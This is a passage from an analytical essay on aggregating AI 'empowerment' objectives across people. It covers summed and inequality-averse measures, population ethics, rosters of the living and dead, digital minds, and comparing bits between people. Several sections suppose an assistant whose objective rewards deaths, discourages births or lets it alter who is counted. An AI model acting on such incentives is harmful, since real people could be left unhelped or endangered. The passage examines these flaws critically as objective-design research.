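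Sen's response was the capability approach. Like that approach, empowerment avoids one problem with utility, which is that people who have adapted to hardship may report being content. The objection about conversion still applies, because it comes from summing across people. A new bus route might open up eight destinations for one person and none for a neighbour whose wheelchair does not fit on the bus. An assistant would count 3 bits for the first person and 0 for the neighbour.

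Defenders of the sum can reply that people with few options are often cheap to help. A ramp that gives someone a second option adds a full bit, while one more option for someone with 1,024 adds about 0.0014. Utilitarians usually defend redistribution in the same way, arguing that a pound does more good for the poor than for the rich. The argument seems right for many cheap and neglected needs, but it does not apply to people whose needs are expensive. If a ramp costs as much as doubling the options of two other people, the assistant will not build it, because doubling their options adds two bits instead of one.

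In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case of this worry, a "utility monster" that gains far more utility from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. A utilitarian would have to give everyone's resources to the monster. The equivalent for summed empowerment would be a person who keeps gaining bits of empowerment at a steady rate when everyone else's returns have flattened.

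Heitzig and Potham reply that capability has a natural range. The chance of attaining a goal can't be more than 1, so nobody can dominate the total through unlimited capability, as a being with unlimited utility could. This argument works for any single goal, but it doesn't limit the number of goals, and a person's power keeps growing with the number they can attain.

The number of bits one person can have depends on the list of goals. If the list has about a million entries, nobody can have more than 20 bits. A person who went from 0 to 20 could make up for 19 others each losing their only bit, which is bad but limited. However, lists grow quickly when goals combine. A model with a thousand independent yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ complete states, and if each of them is a possible goal, someone who controls every feature has 1,000 bits. The maximum therefore depends on how detailed the model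 is. Unlike the plain sum, Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse aggregate guards against one person's huge gain outweighing many other people's losses.

Such a person could exist. Someone who directs a large staff or many AI agents can keep adding independent choices long after a person acting alone would run out of time and attention. If their returns stay linear and even slightly steeper than other people's, an assistant maximising the sum will give them the whole budget.

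### A brake from limited rationality

People can only make use of so many options, and goal-attainment power takes account of this. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses from a menu of *k* options, each leading to a different goal. The parameter β measures how closely choices follow wishes. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and in general they pick the option they want e^β times as often as any other single option. Their chance of getting it is

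p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and their power is log₂(k · p^ζ), where ζ is the exponent that rewards reliability. More options raise *k* but lower *p*. The two effects balance when

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

The earlier example of a person best served by a menu of eight has e^β = 9 and ζ = 2. The table compares two people who are better at choosing, also with ζ = 2.

| | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted option against any other single option | 20 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
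| Best menu size | 19 | 147 |
| Chance of getting the wanted option from that menu | 53% | 50% |
| Power with that menu | 2.4 bits | 5.2 bits |
| Gain from going from 8 options to 16 | 0.25 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Gain from raising β by 1, with 8 options | 0.51 bits | 0.08 bits |

This limits concentration, because once the better chooser has 147 options, adding more reduces their power and an assistant has to help other people instead. Under channel capacity, each doubling of the number of options would still add a full bit for both people.

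But this limit affects the weaker chooser first. Going from 8 options to 16 benefits the person with β = 5 more than three times as much as the person with β = 3, who gains nothing from further options once there are 19. If an assistant helps mainly by adding options, modelling human error makes it favour capable people more than it would under channel capacity. The person with β = 3 is a poor converter in Sen's sense, with a ceiling 2.8 bits lower than the other person's.

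The last row shows the opposite pattern. With eight options each, help with choosing is worth six times as much to the weaker chooser, because the other person hardly makes any mistakes with so few options. An assistant that can explain options, point out errors or ask for confirmation would spend its time on the person who needs it more. Who benefits therefore depends heavily on whether designers let the assistant improve people's decisions or only give them more options. Heitzig and Potham's framework allows both, since the assistant's model can include situations in which people choose more reliably.

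These menus may not be the best ones either. A person with β = 3 gets what they want 74% of the time from eight options but 53% of the time from 19, and the longer menu adds only 0.26 bits. Many people would prefer the shorter one. A higher ζ would shorten the menus, but it would apply to everyone, and the better chooser would still have the higher ceiling.

### Who gains from AI help in practice

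The theory doesn't settle whether capable people have the steeper returns curves, and field studies of AI at work have had mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer conversations. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

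A randomised experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, first circulated in 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference over five months. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did 15 to 20% better with the mentor, depending on the version of the paper, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did 8 to 10% worse.

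The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Support agents handle similar problems repeatedly, and a novice can send a good suggested reply without knowing why it is good. Business owners make open-ended decisions and have to judge which advice to follow. If so, skilled people would have the steeper curves where using AI requires judgement, and unskilled people would have them where AI replaces judgement. Two studies are not enough to establish this, and both used models several generations older than today's, which can do much more of the work themselves.

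Equal percentage increases in options add equal numbers of bits, so percentage gains are what matter when adding bits across people. If business owners' options changed in proportion to their results, the stronger owners in Kenya would have gained 0.20 to 0.26 bits each and the weaker ones would have lost 0.12 to 0.15. An assistant maximising the sum would then offer the mentor only to the stronger owners. The weaker owners would avoid that loss, but they would get no help unless the assistant had something else to offer.

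But both studies measured output, which may be a poor guide to empowerment. A support agent who resolves more issues does not necessarily have more control over what happens next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to the others. A novice who always sends the suggested reply may serve customers better than before, but the result may carry less information about the novice's own choices. In that case, the novice's effective empowerment would have fallen as their productivity rose.

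## Deciding whom to count when population can change

The division of help between Ana and Ben assumed that both already existed and would go on living. But many systems influence who exists and for how long. Hospital triage software affects who survives, and housing policy affects how many children people have. A company running digital minds, meaning software that might one day count as a person, could copy one in seconds. The designer of such a system has to decide whom to count, and how that list changes when somebody is born or dies.

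### More people with fewer options

Channel capacity is never negative, so adding a person can't lower the total unless they take bits away from others. Otherwise, anyone with even one working choice raises it. Ten people with 10 bits each (1,024 options per person) have a total of 100 bits, while 101 people with 1 bit each (two options per person) have a total of 101. An assistant that maximises summed empowerment would choose the second population.

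The philosopher Derek Parfit found the same pattern in total utilitarianism in 1984 and called it the repugnant conclusion. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), the conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives "barely worth living".

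Adding options instead of bits reverses the ranking here, because the large group has only 202 options and the small group has 10,240. But 5,121 people with two options each would again rank above the ten. A person with no choice adds one to a sum of options but nothing to a sum of bits, so under a sum of options 10,241 people with no choice would also rank above the ten.

Limited resources do not prevent the problem. Suppose an assistant has 3,000 units of resources, and each unit gives one person one option.

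| People | Options each | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 8.2 | 82 |
| 100 | 30 | 4.9 | 491 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.6 | 1,585 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If R units are split equally among N people, the total is N · log₂(R/N), which is largest when each person has about 2.7 options, or three in whole numbers. Concave returns led the assistant to share help equally within a fixed group. When the size of the group can change, the same returns lead it to spread resources over more people until each has only about three options.

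The resources needed to keep a person alive limit this effect. If each person needs 100 units of support beyond those that provide options, the best number of options per person rises to about 38, or 5.2 bits. Humans need a lot of support, so the effect may be mild for them. Software programs that need almost no resources to run would end up with about three options each.

### Where zero lies

When the group is fixed, where the scale starts doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes. Subtracting 1 bit from each of ten people lowers every possible total by 10. But subtracting 1 bit from everyone in the two populations above lowers the large one's total from 101 to 0 and the small one's from 100 to 90, which reverses their ranking.

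Changing the world model's level of detail can have the same effect. If the model merges outcomes in pairs, each person loses 1 bit and the large group's total falls to zero. If it splits every outcome into two that people can choose between, the totals become 202 and 110. A programmer who refines a map could therefore accidentally change how much an additional person is worth.

Whether goal-attainment power can fall below zero depends on how it is defined. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham consider a person for whom each of *k* goals comes about with probability 1/*k*, whatever the person does. With ζ = 2, this person has −log₂ *k* bits. For eight goals, the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, and its base-2 logarithm gives −3 bits. Somebody for whom one outcome is certain, whatever they do, has 0 bits. Too long a menu can also make power negative. The person in the earlier example whose power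 fell to zero with a menu of 64 would have −0.8 bits with a menu of 128.

With a plain sum of figures like these, an assistant could raise the total by 3 bits by preventing the birth of someone whose life depends entirely on chance. The 2026 version reverses this incentive. Its required goal, which the present state already satisfies, adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, so the same person contributes log₂ 1.125, or 0.17 bits, and the assistant has a reason to create more such people. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham still use the −log₂ *k* case, without that requirement, to argue for ζ = 2.

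### Whether the repugnant conclusion is a reason to reject the sum

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, and many more think that a theory can imply it and still be good. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 signatories agree that a view can be adequate without avoiding it. They disagree about why, and some of their reasons apply better to bits than others.

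One reason is that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, so they can't grasp how much good many billions of modest lives might add up to. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, replied that people who can't picture such numbers still understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better. The argument does little to help a defender of summed empowerment anyway, since anyone can picture 101 people. The number is so small because of the logarithm. A person with 1,024 options has 512 times as many options as a person with two, but only ten times as many bits.

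Other defenders, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and J. L. Mackie, have suggested that a life barely worth living may not be terrible, and may even resemble an ordinary privileged life today. This defence does not apply to bits either. A life just above zero welfare is by definition slightly good for the person living it, but someone just above 0 bits can make a small difference to what happens and may still be miserable.

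Another argument, which Parfit called the mere addition paradox, proceeds by small steps. Suppose ten people have 10 bits each. The first step adds ten others with 4 bits each, without affecting the original ten. The second gives all twenty people 8 bits, which raises the average and the total and removes the inequality. If the first step made things no worse and the second made them better, twenty people with 8 bits are better than ten with 10. Repeating the steps eventually produces a vast population with hardly any choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion because the premises of arguments like this are so hard to give up. The first premise is easier to reject in the version about bits. It is hard to object to adding people who are glad to be alive, but we can't tell whether someone is glad to be alive from knowing that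 they have 4 bits.

Zuber and colleagues also mention that the enormous population may never be possible, in which case theories that disagree about it could still agree on every real decision. This seems a fair defence of the sum for an assistant that only affects human births, which are slow and take many resources, but it is much weaker for software that can make copies.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid the conclusion. Parfit argued that many lives of high quality are better than any number of much less good lives, because the worse lives would lack the best things in life. In the extreme case, they would contain only "muzak and potatoes". But a person with 1 bit of empowerment has less of the same thing that a person with 10 bits has. A designer could declare that no number of people below 3 bits outweighs a group above it, but then a hundredth of a bit could determine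 whether a larger group can ever outweigh a smaller one. Parfit avoids such a sharp line by arguing that very different lives are only imprecisely comparable, but bits can be compared precisely. To use his solution, the designer would have to say which outcomes are most valuable, which the empowerment objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another proposal is that each additional person adds less value than the one before, so that the value added by population size has an upper limit. Parfit objected that additional lives full of suffering do not become less bad as their number grows. This objection applies with less force to empowerment, because nobody's channel capacity is negative. In large populations, however, such views behave like averaging.

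A few philosophers deny that "better than" is transitive. On their view, Z can be better than B, and B better than A, without Z being better than A. An assistant that ranks futures by giving each one a score can't adopt this view, because the ordering of scores is always transitive.

### The average

Maximising average empowerment avoids the repugnant conclusion, since an average of 10 bits ranks above an average of 1. But it has other consequences that most people would find at least as bad, such as ranking a single person with 11 bits above ten billion people with 10 bits each.

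The average also rises whenever somebody below it is no longer counted. Nine people with 10 bits and one with none have an average of 9. If the tenth person dies and leaves the roster, the average rises to 10. The assistant would have to give that person 10 bits to reach the same average by helping. In a group with an average of 15 bits, the death of someone with 14 also counts as an improvement, so the person at risk need not be badly off.

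Averaging also gives odd results for births. If there are nine people with 10 bits each, adding one person with no choice lowers the average to 9, while adding nine people with 7 bits (128 options) each lowers it to 8.5. An assistant that maximizes the average would therefore prefer to add the one person with no choice. Worse, average utilitarianism implies that adding millions of tormented people can improve a world if they suffer slightly less than the one person already there. That objection applies to power only under definitions that allow negative power.

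### The inequality-averse aggregate

Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, which gives extra bits less weight the more powerful their holder is, moves even further from the plain sum. For N people with *x* bits each, it simplifies to

P = −log₂ ( N · 2^(−ξx) ) = ξx − log₂ N

Each doubling of the population lowers the score by one bit. With ξ = 1, everyone's options have to double to make up for it. Ten people with 10 bits each score 6.7, and 101 people with 1 bit each score −5.7, so the aggregate avoids the repugnant conclusion. But eight billion people with 20 bits each, or about a million options per person, score −12.9, while one person with no choice scores 0 and an empty population scores infinity.

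This behaviour comes from one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, which requires that adding a person with unlimited bits of power leave the aggregate unchanged. Adding anyone with less therefore lowers it, and removing a person raises it as much as making them all-powerful would. The closest view in population ethics is Christoph Fehige's, which holds that frustrated desires count against a life and satisfied ones count for nothing, so a very happy population can be worse than no population.

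With a small group and ξ = 1, the results are as follows.

| | Summed bits | Aggregate P |
|---|---|---|
| Three people with 2 bits each | 6 | 0.42 |
| A fourth person is born, also with 2 bits | 8 | 0 |
| One of the three dies and leaves the roster | 4 | 1 |
| One of the three dies and stays on it at 0 bits | 4 | −0.58 |

The birth would leave P unchanged only if the other three people each went from four options to six. A death counts as a gain or a loss depending only on whether the dead person is still counted. Under the plain sum this choice doesn't matter, because the dead person would add zero to the total.

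These figures come from applying the published formula to a case that Heitzig and Potham do not analyse. Their formula takes the set of people as given. They say of changing populations in the 2025 version that issues might arise in very large contexts, "just like with any other alignment approach", and in the 2026 version that issues are likely to arise there. The formula gives troubling results even with three people, although a designer could avoid the worst of them by keeping the dead on the list.

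Heitzig and Potham also describe a variant that combines each person's power over time before aggregating across people, but the difficulty remains. Suppose a person has 2 bits at every step, the discount is 0.9 per step, and the other parameters are 1. If the person lives indefinitely, their lifetime power is −1.3 bits. If they die after the first step and the calculation stops there, it is 2 bits. If the calculation continues with the dead person at 0 bits, it is −3.2 bits.

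Economists who measure poverty have the same problem. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2007) points out that all the commonly used poverty measures fall when a poor person dies because of poverty. One remedy is to keep counting people who died early and assign them an invented income. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* discusses whether to do this for everyone who died early or only for the poor, and whether to use their former income or a lower one.

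The level assigned to the dead matters just as much for empowerment. If the dead person in the table stayed on the roster at their former 2 bits, P would remain 0.42 and the assistant would be indifferent to the death. *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière) uses the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. There is no such level in bits, because bits do not measure whether life is worth continuing.

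### Rules for the roster

**People alive now.** An assistant could count only the people alive when it makes a plan. Births would matter only through their effects on those people. A baby takes up much of its parents' time and would not itself be counted, so the assistant would often discourage having one. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* reaches a similar result for welfare. If only people who will exist anyway count, and the best outcome for them has no additional people, then adding anyone is wrong.

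A death lowers the sum by the bits the person would have had in later years. New copies of a digital mind add nothing to it, so the assistant would make them only as tools for people already on the roster. It would also give people alive now one more bit each even if everyone born later lost five. The next plan would start from a new roster, which would include children whose interests did not count in the previous plan.

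A related rule also counts future people who will exist whatever the assistant does. This might work for a system with little influence, but a widely used one affects when people meet and conceive, so very few people in the distant future would exist whatever it did. Parfit describes a woman who is ill and would have a disabled child if she conceived now. If she waits a few months, she will have a different, healthy child. Suppose the first child would have 2 bits of empowerment and the second 3. Most people think she should wait, but the rule gives no weight to the difference between the children because the existence of each depends on her choice.

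**Everyone who will ever live.** Counting both possible children gives the expected answer, because 3 bits is more than 2. An assistant that counts whoever is alive at each future step and adds up the steps is in effect following this rule too. It would encourage a birth whenever the child would have more bits over a lifetime than others would lose. A death lowers the total, but if a person with 5 bits dies and a new person has 5 bits over the years the first would have lived, the total is unchanged. In a rescue, the assistant would save one person with 20 bits rather than 19 people with 1 bit each, if all had equally long to live. Each copy of a digital mind counts in full, so the assistant would keep making copies until the resources would add more bits elsewhere.

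**A critical level.** Some philosophers count only the welfare a person has above a fixed level. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains why a positive level blocks the repugnant conclusion, which is that adding people just above zero then makes things worse. For empowerment the total becomes

Total = Σ ( Eᵢ − c )

With a critical level of *c* = 2 bits, the 101 people with 1 bit each total −101 and the ten with 10 bits each total 80. Parfit notes that such views still imply a weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion, for lives just above the critical level. For example, 801 people with 2.1 bits each would total 80.1, slightly more than the ten. He thought this would be much less repugnant if lives at that level were reasonably good, but having 2 bits of empowerment doesn't guarantee a reasonably good life.

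A critical level can also wrongly favor adding one person with no choice over adding several people who have some. If the level is 2 bits, adding that person lowers the total by 2 bits, while adding five people with 1.5 bits each lowers it by 2.5. This resembles what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with terrible lives can be better than adding a larger number whose lives are worth living.

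Deaths are the greater danger, because if the assistant subtracts *c* at every step of a person's life, someone with 1 bit lowers the total for as long as they live, and their death raises it. In population ethics the level normally applies to a whole life, so an early death does not cancel the subtraction. A designer could imitate this by subtracting a fixed amount once, at birth. If the amount is 100 bit-years, where a bit-year is one bit held for one year, a child who will have 1.5 bits for 80 years adds 120 − 100 = 20, while one who will have 1 bit for 80 years adds −20. After the birth, every further year in which the person has any choice raises the total, so the assistant has no incentive to favor the person's death.

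The same charge would deter the assistant from making digital minds that are short-lived or have few options. But a digital mind with 20 bits of empowerment would offset the charge in five years, so the assistant would still make as many of those as it could.

The designer could instead fix the list of people at the start and count anyone who dies as having 0 bits. No death could then raise the average or the inequality-averse aggregate, since channel capacity cannot fall below 0 bits. Under the inequality-averse aggregate with ξ = 1, the assistant in the rescue would save the 19 people with 1 bit each. Their deaths would add 9.5 to the sum of fractions that it tries to keep small, while the death of the person with 20 bits would add about 1.

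The weakness of this rule is that living people can also have 0 bits. Letting a permanently paralysed patient with no means of communication die would not lower P. A newborn baby has better protection, because the assistant expects it to gain bits later. A designer could put the dead below zero, for example at −1 bit, so that a death in the three-person example would lower P to −1.32. That would protect the patient, but the designer would be basing the number on a judgement about how bad death is, which has nothing to do with information theory.

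A fixed list gives no weight to births or new copies, and after about a century almost everyone on it would be dead. If the designer adds each person at birth but still never removes anyone, the plain sum again encourages births, while the aggregate discourages them even more than before, because every newborn eventually dies and then counts as zero permanently. Deleting a temporary copy of a digital mind would count as a death, so an assistant maximising the aggregate would avoid making one.

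### Digital minds and who counts as a person

The definition of empowerment doesn't determine whom to count, because it applies to any agent. Even a thermostat that can reliably switch a heater on or off has 1 bit of empowerment. A sum of welfare excludes things that have no welfare, but a designer who sums empowerment needs a separate criterion to exclude the thermostat.

There is no agreed criterion for counting AI systems. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) surveys proposals that range from giving simple learning programs some ethical consideration, similar to that for simple organisms, to limiting moral consideration to human-like AIs. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that certain AI systems should receive moral consideration by 2030. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems economic rights like those of companies, which can own property and make contracts. Having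 such rights would not by itself be a reason to put an AI system on the roster, just as it is not a reason to include a company.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) recommends assigning probabilities to ethical views as well as to facts. It judged that sentience was relatively likely to be enough for moral standing, but that AI systems of that time were relatively unlikely to be sentient. A designer could apply this approach by multiplying a digital mind's bits by the probability that it counts. But a million copies with 1 bit each and a 1% chance of counting would add 10,000 bits in expectation, as much as a thousand people with 10 bits each.

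AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a hostile commentary on utilitarians at AI companies, argues that anyone who maximises total wellbeing and counts AIs impartially could recommend that AIs replace humanity. It discusses a compromise from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds with a great capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. The essay's claims about what people at these companies would do are speculative, but its central argument needs fewer assumptions when applied to total empowerment in bits, because a digital mind would not need to feel anything to have empowerment.

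If people's options were proportional to their resources, cutting everyone to 0.01% of what they had would mean each person lost log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Someone with 20 bits would have 6.7 left. Adding about 5.3 billion digital minds with 20 bits each would offset this loss for eight billion people. Under the inequality-averse aggregate with ξ = 1, no number of digital minds could offset it, because each one added to the roster lowers the score.

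Both objectives give an assistant a reason to change the list of who counts, if it can. An assistant that maximises the sum would gain by adding doubtful cases, and one that maximises the aggregate would gain by removing the least empowered people, so the assistant must not control who counts.

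## Putting different people's bits on one scale

Even after a designer has decided whom to include, adding up everyone's bits assumes that an extra bit for one person is worth as much as an extra bit for another. A bit has an exact definition, but each person's figure depends on how someone has modeled their situation, so two people with identical lives can get very different figures.

### Why bits add within one life

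As the example of eight dinners and four films showed, bits add when one person makes independent choices. Heitzig and Potham derive the logarithm in goal-attainment power from an axiom to this effect. Suppose a person's work and home life do not affect each other, and each possible goal combines something at work with something at home. If the person has a 1/2 chance of getting what they want at work and a 1/2 chance at home, they have a 1/4 chance of getting both. Because chances multiply, the sums inside the logarithm multiply too. If X is the sum for work and Y the sum for home, the axiom requires a function F such that

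F(X · Y) = F(X) + F(Y)

The only increasing functions with this property are logarithms, F(X) = λ · log₂ X, where λ can be any positive number.

Heitzig and Potham set λ to 1 so that the result is in bits. The axiom also holds with λ = 2, which turns the 3 + 2 = 5 bits from the dinners and films into 6 + 4 = 10. A designer could use λ = 1 for Ana and λ = 2 for Ben, and the parts of each life would still add up. But adding Ana's total to Ben's would then be like adding a number of miles to a number of kilometres, which doesn't give a distance in either unit.

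Additivity within a life therefore does not determine how many of Ben's bits equal one of Ana's. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham call their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", because their aggregate transforms each person's figure again before combining them. The plain sum has no second transformation, so the unit the designer picks for each person directly affects the total.

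### What a sum has to compare

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences or welfare into one ranking, have worked out which comparisons between people a sum needs. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) consider a planner who has a figure for each person's welfare in each possible state of society. Building on work by Amartya Sen, they ask how the planner can rank these states if people's gains are comparable but their levels are not. The ranking must then stay the same if the planner adds a different constant to each person's figures or multiplies everyone's figures by the same positive number.

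They add three conditions. The ranking of two states must depend only on people's figures in those two states. A change that benefits someone and harms nobody must be an improvement. Swapping figures between people must not change how a state ranks. Adding up the figures is the only rule that meets all the requirements.

The same arithmetic applies to bits. Suppose Ana has 5 bits and Ben has 1, and an assistant can give Ana 2 more or Ben 3 more.

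| | Total if it helps Ana | Total if it helps Ben | Who gets the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7 + 1 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Ben |
| Ana's figures raised by 10 | 17 + 1 = 18 | 15 + 4 = 19 | Ben |
| Ana's figures doubled | 14 + 1 = 15 | 10 + 4 = 14 | Ana |

The 10 extra bits cancel out because the population is fixed. Doubling Ana's figures also doubles her gain, which is enough to change the decision.

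Everyone's scale has the same zero, because 0 bits always means no influence. But d'Aspremont and Gevers show that a common zero does not help their planner if each person still has a separate unit. The only rules that then meet the first two conditions are dictatorial, meaning that one person's preferences decide the ranking.

Their result allows figures of any size, including negative ones, and a common zero that can move. Channel capacity has a fixed zero and is never negative, so the designer can instead multiply people's bits, as proportional fairness in effect does with data rates. In the example, helping Ben then wins by 20 to 7, or by 40 to 14 if Ana's figures are doubled. But if anyone is certain to have 0 bits, every product is zero and the assistant has no reason to help anybody else.

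The theorem is also a weaker argument for the sum than it seems. It assumes that the planner cannot compare levels of welfare, and d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this is why the sum ignores how welfare is distributed. But a designer who can say that Ana's bit equals Ben's can usually also say who has more bits. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls the restriction on comparing levels somewhat arbitrary and derives a similar result without it. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse aggregate does compare levels, so it needs a more exact scale than the sum does. Adding 10 bits to all of Ana's figures would make her look well off and reduce the weight of her gains about a thousandfold (with ξ = 1).

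### How modelling choices change the size of a bit

Suppose two people do the same job in identical offices, but the model of the first office distinguishes 1,000 states and the model of the second only 10, perhaps because the first building has more sensors. If each person can reliably bring about every state in their own model, the first has log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits of empowerment and the second has log₂ 10 = 3.32. The first person therefore scores 6.6 bits higher, even though the two have the same lives.

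If the gap were the same in every future, it would cancel out like the 10 bits in the table. But suppose a fault has left both people with no control over their offices, and the assistant has time to repair only one. Repairing the first office adds 9.97 bits and repairing the second adds 3.32. Since 1,000 is 10 × 10 × 10, the first repair counts exactly three times as much. An assistant maximising the total would repair the first office rather than two offices like the second.

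Uneven detail in the model can also distort decisions about one person. If the model distinguishes 1,000 states at someone's office and 10 at their home, the assistant has a reason to keep them at the office.

Modeling each separate thing a person controls in more detail has the same effect as changing λ. If a home has ten dials and the model gives each dial two settings, the person has 10 bits. If it gives each dial four settings, they have 20 bits, and an eleventh dial would add 2 bits instead of 1.

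Sensor noise makes the same control count for fewer bits. Suppose an assistant treats its sensor readings as the outcomes, and a sensor misreads a light switch one time in ten. The switch works perfectly, but instead of 1 bit it gives its owner only 0.53, the same as the unreliable lift in the first section. If a household refuses cameras and the assistant gets poorer readings as a result, each improvement there adds fewer bits, so the assistant will do more for neighbours who accept cameras. Using the person's own senses instead, as in the original definition of empowerment, avoids this problem but gives someone with poor eyesight fewer bits for the same control.

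The time horizon affects people differently because some options take longer to reach. Suppose one person can always get to any of 8 rooms in a single step, but never to more, so they have 3 bits at every horizon. Another person is in a long corridor and at each step can move one place in either direction or stand still. After three steps they can be in any of 7 places, which is 2.8 bits. After four steps there are 9 places, or 3.2 bits, and after a hundred there are 201, or 7.7 bits. A short horizon therefore undervalues the empowerment of people such as students, whose choices take years to have their full effect.

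In goal-attainment power, the discount factor γ acts as a horizon. Suppose an assistant can give one person four goals that are one step away or give a second person sixteen goals that are ten steps away. Each person is certain to reach any goal they choose, and neither can currently attain anything beyond what already holds. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the four near goals add 2.1 bits and the sixteen distant ones add 1.6, so the assistant helps the first person. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 2.3 and 3.8, so it helps the second.

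The list of goals can also distort the figures. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a separate list by making every possible state of the world a goal. This removes one decision, but the person in the first office would then have 1,000 goals and the person in the second would have 10. In their 2025 version, they had rejected single-state goals as too specific and noted that such goals would not behave well when the model becomes more detailed. They also warn that the level of detail and the choice of goals could produce convenient but inaccurate models.

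Finally, goal-attainment power depends on the assistant's estimate of how well each person chooses. The higher the estimate, the more bits it predicts that person will gain from a longer menu. This difference between people can be partly real, since some do make more mistakes than others. But Heitzig and Potham suggest using observations to estimate how well someone chooses, and a person with unusual tastes could easily be mistaken for one who chooses badly. Channel capacity avoids this problem by treating everyone as a perfect chooser.

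### Using one model for everybody

Before adding up bits, it seems a designer should at least use the same map, horizon, goal list and assumptions about behaviour for everyone. The two offices would then have the same number of states. Giving everyone the same λ would also be easier to defend, because two people in the same position would get the same figure.

Goal-attainment power is easier to compare across people than ordinary utility, because everyone's capability for a given goal lies on the same scale from 0 to 1. Heitzig and Potham defined goals as events partly for this reason. They also hope to derive the list of goals from language models' general knowledge of human goals, without collecting data about individuals.

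But the same model can capture one person's options much better than another's. If the model is a map divided into one-metre squares, a warehouse worker who can stop anywhere on a floor 100 metres square has log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, while a watchmaker who can make thousands of different adjustments without leaving the bench has 0. If the model is a list of 512 sporting goals and two religious ones, someone who can attain all the sporting goals has 9 bits, and someone who can attain only the religious ones has 1. Using a common scale for each goal does not correct this difference, because it comes from the number of goals of each kind on the list.

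Philosophers who try to measure freedom have the same difficulty. Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* discusses the economist Robert Sugden's objection that nobody can divide a person's freedom into countable options without already having a view about what matters. The political philosopher Ian Carter, who has proposed measuring freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make, replies to Sugden in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021). Carter accepts that the choice of measure may rest on ethical reasons, but says the measure itself can still leave out how valuable each option is.

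This is a reasonable answer to Sugden, but an AI designer's choice can still do harm. The choice between metres and millimetres for the map may determine whether the AI helps the warehouse worker or the watchmaker, who have opposite interests in it.

### Scaling each person to their own maximum

Another remedy is to divide each person's bits by the maximum that person could have, so everyone's score runs from 0 to 1. Both office workers then score 1 when their controls work and 0 when they do not, so the assistant has no reason to repair one office before the other.

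However, this changes how much each person's gains count. One more bit adds 0.05 to the score of someone whose maximum is 20 bits, but 0.5 to the score of someone whose maximum is 2. That may appeal to a designer who worries about capable people receiving most of the help, but a low maximum can also hide a disadvantage. Suppose a wheelchair user in a city without ramps can have at most 2 bits and has both. Their score is 1, so the assistant treats them as fully empowered. If the designer instead sets the maximum at 5 bits, which the wheelchair user could have with ramps, their score is 0.4 and the assistant has a reason to build ramps. The designer has to decide which changes to the world count as possible in order to set anyone's maximum.

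Scaling also lets the decision depend on outcomes that aren't among the options. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a maximum of 4 bits, and the assistant must choose between giving Ana 4 bits and Ben 2, or Ana 2 and Ben 3. The scores are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so it chooses the first. If an invention that neither option uses then raises Ana's maximum to 16 bits, the scores become 0.75 and 0.875, and the assistant chooses the second. This violates the first condition in d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem, that a comparison of two states should depend only on people's figures in those states.

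### Weighting by importance: Taylor and Carter

A common model and personal scaling both treat trivial and important options alike. The philosopher Charles Taylor objected to counting options this way in a 1979 essay, *What's wrong with negative liberty*. He compared London with Albania, where people had much less religious freedom but also far fewer traffic lights. If one counted the acts that people were free to perform, Albania might come out as freer. Taylor thought this absurd, because religion matters far more to people than having to stop at a junction.

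Counting bits can give the same result. Suppose a driver meets ten red lights a day, and each removes a yes-or-no choice that the model records separately. The driver loses 70 bits a week, while a worshipper whose weekly religious service is banned loses 1 bit.

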